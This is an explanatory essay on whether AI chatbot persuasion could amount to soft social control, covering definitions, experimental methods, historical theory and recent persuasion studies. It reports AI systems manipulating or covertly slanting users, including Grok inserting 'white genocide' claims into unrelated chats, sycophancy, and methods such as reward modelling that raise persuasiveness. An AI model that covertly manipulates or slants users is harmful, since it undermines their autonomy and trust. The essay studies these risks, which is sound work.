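# Whether AI Persuasion Can Enable Soft, Non-Coercive Social Control

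## What soft control means and how influence is measured

Soft control is the lasting ability of one actor, such as a government, party or company, to steer the beliefs and conduct of many people in a chosen direction without threats or force. The idea that rulers can govern through comfort as well as fear is old, but chatbots give it a new form. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are systems that learn from text to produce fluent replies. These chatbots can hold private conversations with millions of people at once, and whoever runs them can change how they answer. Experiments have shown that a single conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions. Whether such shifts could add up to control is a separate question, and answering it requires carefully defined terms because writers on AI influence use the same words for different things.

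### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest term. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, by Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines it as any case in which an AI system gets a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. To know that a chatbot influenced someone, a researcher therefore has to know what that person would have thought without it.

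Authors disagree about how much the word persuasion should cover. Some include force and threats, while others reserve it for rational persuasion alone. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) presents its definition as a middle position. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

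The chapter on influence in Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, has several of the same authors but a looser scheme. It lists rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation but leaves open whether any of them falls under another. Coercion covers cases where a person acts because they had "no acceptable alternative". Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. In the chapter's example, a person with plenty of water in the desert charges a high price to someone dying of thirst. The buyer still benefits from the purchase, so exploitation doesn't always leave its victim worse off.

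Persuasion in the broad sense is changing someone's belief, attitude or action by communication. In the strict sense, it means doing so by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement, and coercion relies on threats or on the lack of an acceptable alternative. Soft control excludes coercion by definition, but it could use honest argument, manipulation or both. The two are often combined. El-Sayed and colleagues, for example, describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

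Such mixtures make it hard to measure manipulation alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates harm in the process (a chatbot's use of manipulative techniques) from harm in the outcome (what people end up believing or doing). It calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because beliefs may change through good arguments as well as tricks. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) barely distinguishes persuasion from manipulation and treats a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation" together. A large shift of opinion in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

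Many authors take covertness as the mark of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the common definition, influence toward a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. Gabriel and colleagues hold only that covertness is typical, since the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples. Ordinary people seem to see covertness differently. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 adults in the UK to rate 40 influence techniques on scales from 1 to 7. Participants rated threats as the most open technique (1.71 for covertness) and "be friendly and helpful" as the most covert (5.06), although the researchers had predicted that manipulative and coercive techniques would seem the most hidden. Friendliness also got the lowest rating for harm and the highest for effectiveness, slightly ahead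 of logical reasons and evidence. These are impressions of imagined requests, and perceived effectiveness is only a rough guide to actual effectiveness, but the ratings suggest that people may find it hardest to see the purpose behind influence that they like.

### Three tests for soft control

Social control is a term from sociology for the means by which a group or an authority gets people to keep to its rules, from courts and police to gossip and praise. Soft control is a narrower thing, and three tests pick it out:

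1. An actor directs it, in the sense that somebody chooses where people should end up.
2. It lasts long enough to shape what people go on to believe and do.
3. It moves many people the same way.

The third test concerns the direction of influence, and the arguments can differ from person to person. Personalisation means adapting a chatbot's replies to information about the user, from a profile or past conversations. A personalised chatbot could give a nurse and a banker quite different arguments for the same tax and still push both towards supporting it.

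A public-health campaign comes close to soft control. Suppose a health ministry campaigns against smoking for ten years and smoking falls. The ministry chose the direction, the effect lasts, and many people moved the same way. The campaign passes all three tests on this one habit, which shows that soft control is not bad by definition. But the ministry lacks a general ability to steer people's behavior. It cannot campaign for some other purpose next month and expect the same obedience, and it works in the open, where critics can answer it.

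A single advertisement also has someone directing it and pushes people in a common direction, but it fails the second test because its effect is usually brief and rival advertisers counter it. Many people accept advertising because they expect it in a market. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that this acceptance extends to an AI assistant that a user treats as a friend or therapist.

The third case is a friendly companion chatbot with no agenda, which can still influence its users. Gausen reports a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Such a chatbot may also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter its user. But sycophancy would tend to confirm each person's existing views, so its effects across a population would point in many directions, and nobody would have chosen them. The case fails the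 first and third tests as far as opinions go. It is a less innocent example if the company designed the chatbot to maximise use, because users then move together toward spending more time with the product, as the company wants.

The last case is a chatbot whose owner quietly slants its answers. The first test is met by assumption, and the third could be met because every user gets the same slant. The case then depends on whether the slant changes beliefs and whether the change lasts. This would be covert persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about something else. In overt persuasion, the conversation is openly devoted to arguing a position, as in the voter experiments that Nature Asia (2025) summarizes, where participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

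In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Users noticed this crude slant, and the episode is no evidence that anyone's beliefs changed. A slant can also arise without a plan. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how a language model's own values silently shape its answers. Many users may then encounter the same slant even though nobody chose it, so the first test is not met, at least until an owner notices the slant and decides to keep it.

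### How an operator steers a chatbot

The first of an operator's two main levers is post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it behaves in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used two forms of post-training to make models more persuasive. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. In reward modelling, they trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Neither method is specific to persuasiveness, so an operator could, in principle, select examples and replies for a certain political lean instead.

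The second lever is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives a chatbot and the user normally does not see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that these instructions take precedence over the user's. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted material and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the chatbot should refuse. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and many tell the model not to reveal them.

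An operator can also change a system prompt quickly by editing its text. Neumann and colleagues document the edits to one of Grok's prompts over a single week in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar line, and on 15 July it added an instruction that answers should not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. System prompts can affect a model's bias. In *Value Leakage*, the Claude website's public system prompt cut the measured bias of two Claude models by more than half, compared with no system prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) found that system prompts can also introduce bias, and that their secrecy makes the source of a bias hard to trace.

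Researchers also use system prompts to set up experiments. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared two versions of a chatbot that differed only in their system prompts, one of which encouraged more sycophancy. Any difference in what people decided after using the two versions must come from that instruction or from chance.

### How an experiment measures influence

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's influence through random assignment. A computer randomly assigns people either to talk with the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, so that the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else. The control group then stands in for the "otherwise" in Gausen's definition. Asking people whether a chatbot changed their minds is not much use, since they may not know. Comparing users with non-users is little better, because the two groups probably differed to begin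 with.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on a political issue, talked with a chatbot, and then rated the same statements again. Researchers use the first rating to adjust for where each person started, which makes their estimate of the chatbot's effect more precise. Whether such ratings capture what people really believe is a separate problem.

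Many studies use an active control, a comparison group that also talks with a chatbot, but on an unrelated topic. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the control group chatted about autumn. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, control topics included firefighters and whether cats or dogs make better pets. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used travel. An active control was useful there because half of the study's policy topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and merely talking with a chatbot might change someone's views on those.

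The meaning of a result depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that favoured one side, so their comparison measures how much more a conversation with the chatbot influences people than slanted reading does. That difference could be small even if the cards and the chatbot both influenced people strongly.

In a hypothetical experiment, two thousand people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Half of them, chosen at random, talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other half discuss holidays with a chatbot.

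| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the charge | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Chatbot discusses holidays (active control) | 50 | 52 | +2 |

On a 0 to 100 scale, average agreement rose by 10 points in the persuaded group and by 2 in the control group, which heard no argument, perhaps because people thought harder the second time. The effect is the difference between the two changes, a percentage-point shift of 8. An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest did not move.

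To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the 8-point shift is an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. A shift of 0.32 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1 point would be the same size. These studies need so many people because individual answers vary widely. With 1,000 people in each group, chance typically produces a gap of about 1 point between the groups, but with 20 in each, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 points or more roughly three times in ten.

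An effect reported in percentage points can mean a shift along an attitude scale or a change in the share of people who support something. Velez and colleagues report the effect of one overt conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, in three ways. The conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and moved support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by 21 percentage points. A five-point scale spans four points from end to end, so 0.49 points corresponds to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 21-point figure is larger because it measures the change in how many people support the proposal, and a small shift in attitude can be enough to change whether someone supports it.

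An effect of any size must still pass the three tests. The first is easy to meet in an experiment, because the researcher is the directing actor. The second requires researchers to question people again later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did after a month. The third depends on which way the chatbot argued. Velez and colleagues had theirs argue against each participant's earlier view, so supporters of a basic income heard the case against it and opponents heard the case for it. This is a sound way to test whether a chatbot can change people's views, but even if it had worked perfectly, the two groups would have moved in opposite directions.

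## The argument that persuasion could work as control

### Gentle power before AI

The worry that a government could control people by keeping them comfortable is much older than AI. In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville described in 1840 a kind of oppression that he could not name. The Roman emperors had been violent, he wrote, but their violence fell on relatively few people and left most of daily life alone. He expected despotism in a democratic age to be milder and to reach much further. A "tutelary", or guardian-like, power would see to people's security and pleasures and manage their affairs until they lost the habit of deciding for themselves. Elections would not prevent this, because voters would console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. He thought interference in small matters was especially dangerous, because people meet it every day and gradually give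 up exercising their will.

Tocqueville's guardians rule mostly through small regulations, which have the force of law. In *Brave New World* (1932), the English novelist Aldous Huxley gave psychological techniques a much larger role. His imaginary state conditions children from birth and keeps adults content with entertainment and a drug called soma. In a 1946 foreword, he wrote that an efficient totalitarian state would rule people who need no coercion "because they love their servitude". He also thought that propaganda's greatest successes came from not mentioning certain subjects at all. *Brave New World Revisited* (1958) argues that rewards control behaviour better than punishments in the long run. In a 1962 lecture at Berkeley, *The Ultimate Revolution*, Huxley said that nobody can control a population for long without some consent.

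Huxley's evidence was thin. In the lecture he estimated that about 20 per cent of people are highly suggestible, and that a demagogue who organised enough of them could overthrow any government. He took the figure from hypnotists, from a hospital trial in which about a fifth of patients got as much pain relief from distilled water as from morphine, and from a man who sold recordings to play during sleep. Pain relief from distilled water is weak evidence about political belief. His forecasts were also unreliable. In 1958 he called it "a pretty safe bet" that all overpopulated, underdeveloped countries would be under totalitarian rule within twenty years, but in 1977 Indian voters removed their government in a free election. His point about consent holds up better, because rulers face less resistance when their subjects are content.

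In *Power* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes explained more carefully how such rule could count as power. He started from Robert Dahl's definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured power by counting who won open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people also prevent some disputes by deciding which issues get a hearing. Lukes added a third kind of power, which shapes what people want so that they have no complaint to raise. He called this "the supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *Social theory and the problem of power*, 2013).

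A chatbot could in principle serve all three. Suppose a landlords' association secretly paid to shape a chatbot's answers about housing. The chatbot could argue against rent control when users bring it up, or leave it out when they ask why rents are high. Over several years, it could also lead users to see high rents as a sign of a thriving city, and then they might not look for a remedy.

Lukes's third kind of power is hard to detect because it leaves no open conflict to observe. Lukes (2012) asks how anyone could tell whether people accept an arrangement because someone shaped their beliefs or because they simply agree with it. He also reports an objection from James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and prison camps and concluded that oppressed people often feign consent in public and dissent in private. Random assignment can partly answer Lukes's question, but only while some people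 remain outside the influence, and a society in which everyone had used the same chatbot since childhood would have no control group.

### The same idea applied to AI

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, argue that AI could combine the reach of advertising with the intimacy of a conversation. A celebrity can record one advertisement for millions of people but cannot adapt it to each of them, whereas a virtual companion could. In their example, the companion asks a user about a televised debate and then casts doubt on one candidate's competence in words chosen for that user. Software can also draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, a method that Hackenburg and colleagues later used, and it can return to a subject as often as seems useful without tiring. Burtell and Woodside warn that if most of a society's persuasive power moved into such systems, people's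 beliefs could come to depend on the small group running the systems.

They also give reasons why AI might persuade less well than people do. It has no body language and no first-hand experience. For example, it can write a restaurant review but has never tasted food. People may also distrust a machine if they distrust the company or government behind it, although some people trust machines more than humans.

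*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the GPT-3 era, treats trust as the main route to lasting influence. It proposes a demanding test for whether an AI system is highly persuasive. Researchers would warn a person that the system may lie and manipulate, then let the two talk for as long as the person liked. The system would pass if there were an even chance that the person trusted it more than other sources for the next few days. The essay also describes a more ordinary assistant that gives correct answers about daily life, which its user can check. The user then relies on it for questions they cannot check, and lets it summarise the news.

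The essay argued that developers could train such systems cheaply. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. The essay gave a 15 per cent chance that highly persuasive AI would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 30 per cent chance that the assistant would, but called these numbers "very made-up". Capable assistants have since become ordinary products, which confirms the essay's expectations about the technology but not about its influence on opinion.

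Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, focus on the setting in which people think and choose more than on argument. Their examples include software that suggests the next words as someone writes. A writer who accepts the suggestions may drift towards the opinions in them. They use the term "modulatory power" for control that works by predicting what people will do and intervening when they are undecided. They write that such control can become so subtle that it "masquerades as choice".

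Burtell and Woodside's main example is Cicero, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private. They report that it came first in an eight-game tournament against 21 people. Cicero shows that software can plan a conversation around a goal. But Diplomacy has a clear way to win and its players have to bargain, whereas a citizen can close the chat window. Chaudhary and Penn describe what someone could build by combining existing techniques, but they do not measure whether the combination would persuade a population.

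### The premises and how they multiply

The argument that AI persuasion could amount to soft control needs six premises:

1. Conversations with AI systems can change people's views.
2. The persuasive messages reach most of the population.
3. Most of the people they reach accept them.
4. The changes last, or new messages renew them before they fade.
5. A few actors steer the systems, and they steer in one direction.
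6. Rival persuaders do not cancel the effect.

The second and third premises correspond to two steps in persuasion, receipt and acceptance. Receipt means that a message reaches a person who takes in what it says, and acceptance means that the message then persuades them. A leaflet thrown away unread fails at receipt, and one that a voter reads and rejects fails at acceptance. Most chatbot experiments ensure receipt by recruiting people to hold the conversation. Their average results already account for acceptance, because they include participants who were not persuaded, but they leave out people who would never have had the conversation in ordinary life.

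An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the total. A company wants to raise support for a new airport, and its chatbot raises support by 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale among people who accept its argument. If half of those who hear the argument accept it, an experiment would find an average shift of 10 points. The table applies that shift to the whole population.

| Link | Middling case | Same case, poor receipt | Every link strong |
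|---|---|---|---|
| Shift among people who accept the argument | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Share of adults who use the company's chatbot | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those users whom the argument reaches | 80% | 8% | 90% |
| Share of those reached who accept it | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the shift that lasts until the decision | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Share that survives rival arguments | 80% | 80% | 90% |
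| Average shift in the population | 1.9 points | 0.2 points | 11.8 points |

In the middle case, a 10-point effect in the experiment shrinks to about 2 points across the population. If a tenth as many people receive the message, the total effect is also a tenth as large, whatever the other shares are. Even when every share is 90 per cent, the population moves by little more than half of the original 20 points.

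Multiplying the average probabilities of each step can also mislead, because the steps may depend on each other. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people who follow politics closely receive the most messages but are also the best equipped to reject those that clash with their views. Suppose half the population has a 90 per cent chance of receiving an argument and a 10 per cent chance of accepting it if they do, and the other half has the reverse. The argument would move 9 per cent of people, whereas multiplying the average chances of receipt and acceptance, both 50 per cent, would give 25 per cent.

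### Where the argument could fail

Research on election campaigns casts doubt on the first premise. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people. The advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects were similarly small across parties, types of advertisement and stages of the campaign. Campaigns still spend heavily in the hope of persuading voters. Burtell and Woodside put spending on political advertising before the 2020 US election at more than $14 billion, but that spending is weak evidence that the advertising worked.

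*Risks from AI persuasion* accepts that such effects are small but replies that campaigns have always lacked personal time with voters. A canvasser may get a few minutes at the door, while a companion chatbot could talk with someone every day. The essay suggests that the influence of an opinionated and charismatic spouse is a better comparison, although it notes that good data on spouses are hard to find. General elections are also an unusually hard test because voters usually know the parties and hear from both sides, so one more message may add little. Voters may be easier to move on an unfamiliar policy, and single conversations with chatbots have shifted policy opinions by much more than these advertisements shifted opinions of candidates. The campaign research therefore gives good reason to doubt that anyone can easily steer votes in a national election, but it is weaker evidence about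 long conversations on less familiar subjects.

Operators may struggle to reach people with political arguments because people mostly open chatbots for other reasons. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet may never give an operator a natural opening to raise politics. Proponents of the argument expect more openings as people come to use other services through chatbots. Chaudhary and Penn quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who predicted a language model "on the front end of just about everything". An assistant that chooses and summarises the news could influence users by what it left out, without starting an argument. An operator who forces a subject into unrelated conversations can reach more people, but also gives them more chances to notice, as Grok's users did. Velez and colleagues tried covert persuasion over eight weeks and found little effect on political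 views.

People who do receive a message may still be wary of it. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider who is making it and why, and weigh the reasons given for it. On this view, mass propaganda works mainly when it agrees with what its audience already thinks. One of Mercier's examples is Nazi propaganda, which was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism. Huxley had treated the same propaganda as proof that a skilled speaker could do as he liked with a crowd. *Risks from AI persuasion* adds that our ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people.

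The usual reply to Mercier is that chatbots can earn trust honestly and exploit it later. A user who has received hundreds of correct answers about medicines, tax forms and train times has good grounds for trusting the next one, and ordinary caution won't help them notice if it is slanted. A wary person should also yield to good arguments, which chatbots can produce quickly. But if people yield only to good arguments, operators can persuade them only of views that have good arguments behind them, which limits their control. Operators can loosen that limit by presenting only the true facts that favour one side, so Mercier's case seems strongest against crude falsehoods and weaker against careful selection.

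Even when people accept a message, its effect tends to fade. Kalla and Broockman found that early campaign contact could persuade people when researchers measured its effect immediately, but that the effect had decayed by election day. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a message doesn't have to persuade anyone permanently if the person keeps coming back before the last one has worn off. Repeated conversations could then build a small effect into a large one. If each week's conversations add a shift of *s* points and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives to the following week, the total levels off at *s* / (1 − *r*). With a weekly push of 1 point, that is 2 points if half survives each week and 10 points if nine-tenths survives. This assumes that the fiftieth push works as well as the first, but people may grow bored, become suspicious or have already moved as far as they are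 willing to go.

The premise about steering requires operators to predict the effects of their influence. Burtell and Woodside recall that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but readers responded to his account of the meat industry by demanding safer food. They add that developers do not program a model's behaviour line by line and do not fully understand how to control it. But an operator does not need perfect control to push millions of conversations roughly the same way, and post-training and system prompts already allow some steering. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards whoever has the most money, personal data and AI expertise, or towards states and criminals if the law keeps companies out. This makes concentration plausible, but those few actors may not all want the same thing.

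If AI companies want different things, their efforts may cancel out. Suppose one company has 60 per cent of chatbot users and moves them 5 points towards a policy, while its rival has the other 40 per cent and moves them 5 points away. The average moves by only 1 point, so neither company controls the population, but the two groups of users end up 10 points further apart. Journalists can also expose a slant by putting the same question to several competing chatbots. Burtell and Woodside suggest that one AI system could warn its user about deceptive language from another. Tocqueville similarly looked to a free press, independent associations and the courts to protect people from a mild despotism.

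This protection depends on the market. Most users won't compare answers, and *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that people will become locked in to one assistant as it stores more of their information. Competing products could also share a slant. Chaudhary and Penn cite the worry that many applications built on the same few models could spread a single, socially dominant perspective. In 1958 Huxley described a similar danger in the newspaper industry, where rising paper and machinery costs had closed small papers and left a few large companies in control.

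A government could also make every provider favor the same views. In the essay's hypothetical examples, authoritarian states press companies to promote the approved ideology, and democratic ones require assistants to pass on official guidance about elections. Competition would then offer little protection. But a state that punishes companies for disobeying is using coercion indirectly, even if the citizens who use the chatbots never feel threatened. In an open market with several popular chatbots and a free press, the premise that rivals will not interfere seems the hardest of the six to satisfy for long.

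### Influence that nobody directs

AI systems could also change opinions without anyone choosing the direction. Developers often train chatbots on users' reactions, and users tend to reward answers they like. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that assistants trained this way will learn to give people strong arguments for what they already believe and weak arguments for the other side. Burtell and Woodside describe a related fear that a system that recommends videos or posts might make its users' tastes more extreme because extreme tastes are easier to predict. Berkeley researchers found in a simulation that a recommendation system could shift preferences away from their natural course, but it was unclear whether this happens to real users.

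Small pressures of this kind could add up across a society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Kulveit and others that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from what people want because their incentives reward the drift. No single company or government would have to plan it.

Writers disagree about whether such a process is a form of power. Lukes would count it, because he holds that the powerful can shape what others want without intending to, and that a system can favour some groups in ways no individual chose. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so nobody controls a drift that nobody set as a goal. They add that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it, as when a public's opinions follow the by-products of chatbot training. That public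 has lost some control over its own thinking, but it is not under anyone's soft control, because nobody chose the direction.

In the difficult cases, an actor chooses a goal and changes people's opinions as a side effect of pursuing it. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) uses the term "social machine" for a system of people and technology that performs a joint task, and notes that the people in it may not know what the task is. One of the paper's examples is a guessing game in which two strangers try to describe the same picture with the same word. Its designers calculated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month. They wrote the rules to collect these labels, though the players only wanted to play. A company that tunes its chatbot to keep people talking is in a similar position to the designers, except that any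 change in users' political views is unintended.

However, an accidental effect could become a policy if someone in power chose to preserve it. Huxley wrote that commercial and political organisations were consciously accelerating "impersonal forces". A government might, for example, learn that a popular chatbot is making its users lose interest in local politics, and quietly persuade the company not to fix the problem. Opinion surveys would look the same before and after that decision, so an investigator would need the company's or the government's records to discover it.

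## How far one conversation moves opinions

The claim that a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's views has the best evidence of the six premises. Three groups of researchers have tested it in large studies, using chatbots that openly argued a position. Two of the studies came out together in December 2025, one on elections in three countries and one on hundreds of British political issues. The third, from March 2026, compared newer models with campaign advertisements. The headline effects range from 3 points to more than 20, but the researchers did not all measure the same thing, so a bigger number does not always mean a more persuasive chatbot.

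### Candidates in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, first studied 2,306 Americans in the months before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. They then talked for about eight minutes with a randomly assigned chatbot, which was instructed to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump while staying positive, respectful and factual. Participants rated their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

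After talking with chatbots that argued for opposite sides, the two groups stood 2.9 points apart, so each chatbot moved the average person by less than that. The effect was larger on opponents, since committed Harris supporters could not move much closer to her. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot. Supporters became slightly more likely to say they would vote.

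In the journal's review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee questioned whether the American result, a shift of 2 or 3 points, would matter in a national election full of competing messages. Another pointed out that a voter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little. Stated voting intentions also shifted, though nobody checked how participants actually voted. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris chatbot than after the pro-Trump one, and the share for Trump was 2.2 points lower.

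The effects in Canada and Poland were more than three times the American one. Among 1,530 Canadians, the gap between people who talked with a chatbot for Mark Carney and people who talked with one for Pierre Poilievre was 10.0 points. Among 2,118 Poles, the same gap for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki was 9.9 points. The Canadian chatbots ran on models from three developers, including two models that anyone can download, and Lin and colleagues found no reliable difference between the models. They did not test why the effects were larger than in the United States. A likely reason is that most Americans had already heard almost everything about Trump.

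A fourth experiment fits that explanation. Shortly before the same American election, 501 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without an extreme view, people who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. Strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable than a control group, and strong supporters 5.6 points less favourable. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the true figure for them could be anywhere from about 6 to 24 points. Their views on related subjects changed less. They softened by 7.6 points on legalising drugs in general, and their views on cannabis did not measurably change. An operator who wanted to change people's whole outlook would therefore have to persuade them on more than one issue.

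### Nineteen models and 707 positions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 19 models and 707 political positions. British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, talked with a chatbot for 2 to 10 turns. The chatbot argued for a fixed position regardless of the participant's existing view, so it pushed everyone the same way on each issue, as soft control would require.

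The study's best-known number is its total of 76,977 participants. Hackenburg and colleagues use the word "participants" for this total, as do Vargiu and Nai (2025), who wrote of nearly 77,000 in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. But the total counts people again if they returned for another of the three experiments. Based on the team's own count of Prolific accounts, 42,357 different people took part. This probably changes the average effects little, but they describe a smaller group, many of whom were willing to take part again.

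On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with a control group. Among people who had initially disagreed, it moved them 15.2 points. Much of this effect did not require dialogue. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Argyle et al. (2025) found even less advantage in dialogue. Four kinds of persuasive AI all changed attitudes, but neither interaction nor tailoring did much better than a single generic message. Their study was smaller, so it could easily have missed a gain of 3 points.

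Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the levers that an operator might pull to make a chatbot more persuasive.

| Lever | Change in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training | +1.6 points |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 points |
| Reward modelling on open models | +2.3 points |
| Reward modelling on commercial models | +0.6 points |
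| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, against plain instructions | +2.3 points |
| Personalisation | +0.4 points |

Computing power is a rough measure of a model's size. The cleanest test of its effect used open models that the team trained for conversation in an identical way. Each tenfold increase in computing power moved opinions by another 1.8 points. The team found no reliable link among commercial models, whose makers train them in different, undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), though both are probably much larger. Vargiu and Nai also note this contrast between size and training in their commentary. If size mattered most, persuasive power would belong to whoever could afford the biggest computers.

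Some of the most effective ways to make a model more persuasive need little computing power. Reward modelling, which picks the best of several draft replies, raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9. That made the model, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This helps small actors who want to persuade, but it also helps their rivals, which makes it harder for a few actors to steer everyone. A large company would still have its existing users, which reward modelling can't give a small group.

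Personalisation did surprisingly little. The team tried three versions, and none added as much as 1 point in any experiment. In the simplest, the chatbot saw the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The other two used such details, along with age, gender, party and other facts, to train either the chatbot or the model that chose its replies. Lin and colleagues found something similar in Poland, where removing personalisation cut the effect by 1.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other trials have had mixed results on how much tailoring helps. A small average gain suggests that people respond to much the same arguments, at least on policy questions and within a few minutes.

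To estimate how far an operator could move opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of AI model, training, instructions and personalisation. Those conversations moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

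Chatbots matter more for politics if they can do something that campaigns cannot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested whether they can, using seven leading models of 2025 and 19,145 Prolific participants. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no significant difference between an older chatbot and human campaigners' messages.

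In an August 2025 experiment, some participants watched a real 30- to 60-second advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others talked with one of four chatbots that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points, and each had a larger effect than the advertisement. These figures measure changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4.

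The comparison on a second issue, raising the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead borrowed a result from the earlier study, 9.7 points, and adjusted it to 5.9 to account for differences between the two groups of people. Chatbots that argued against the rise increased opposition by 13.6 points, which is 7.7 points more than the adjusted figure and 3.9 more than the unadjusted one.

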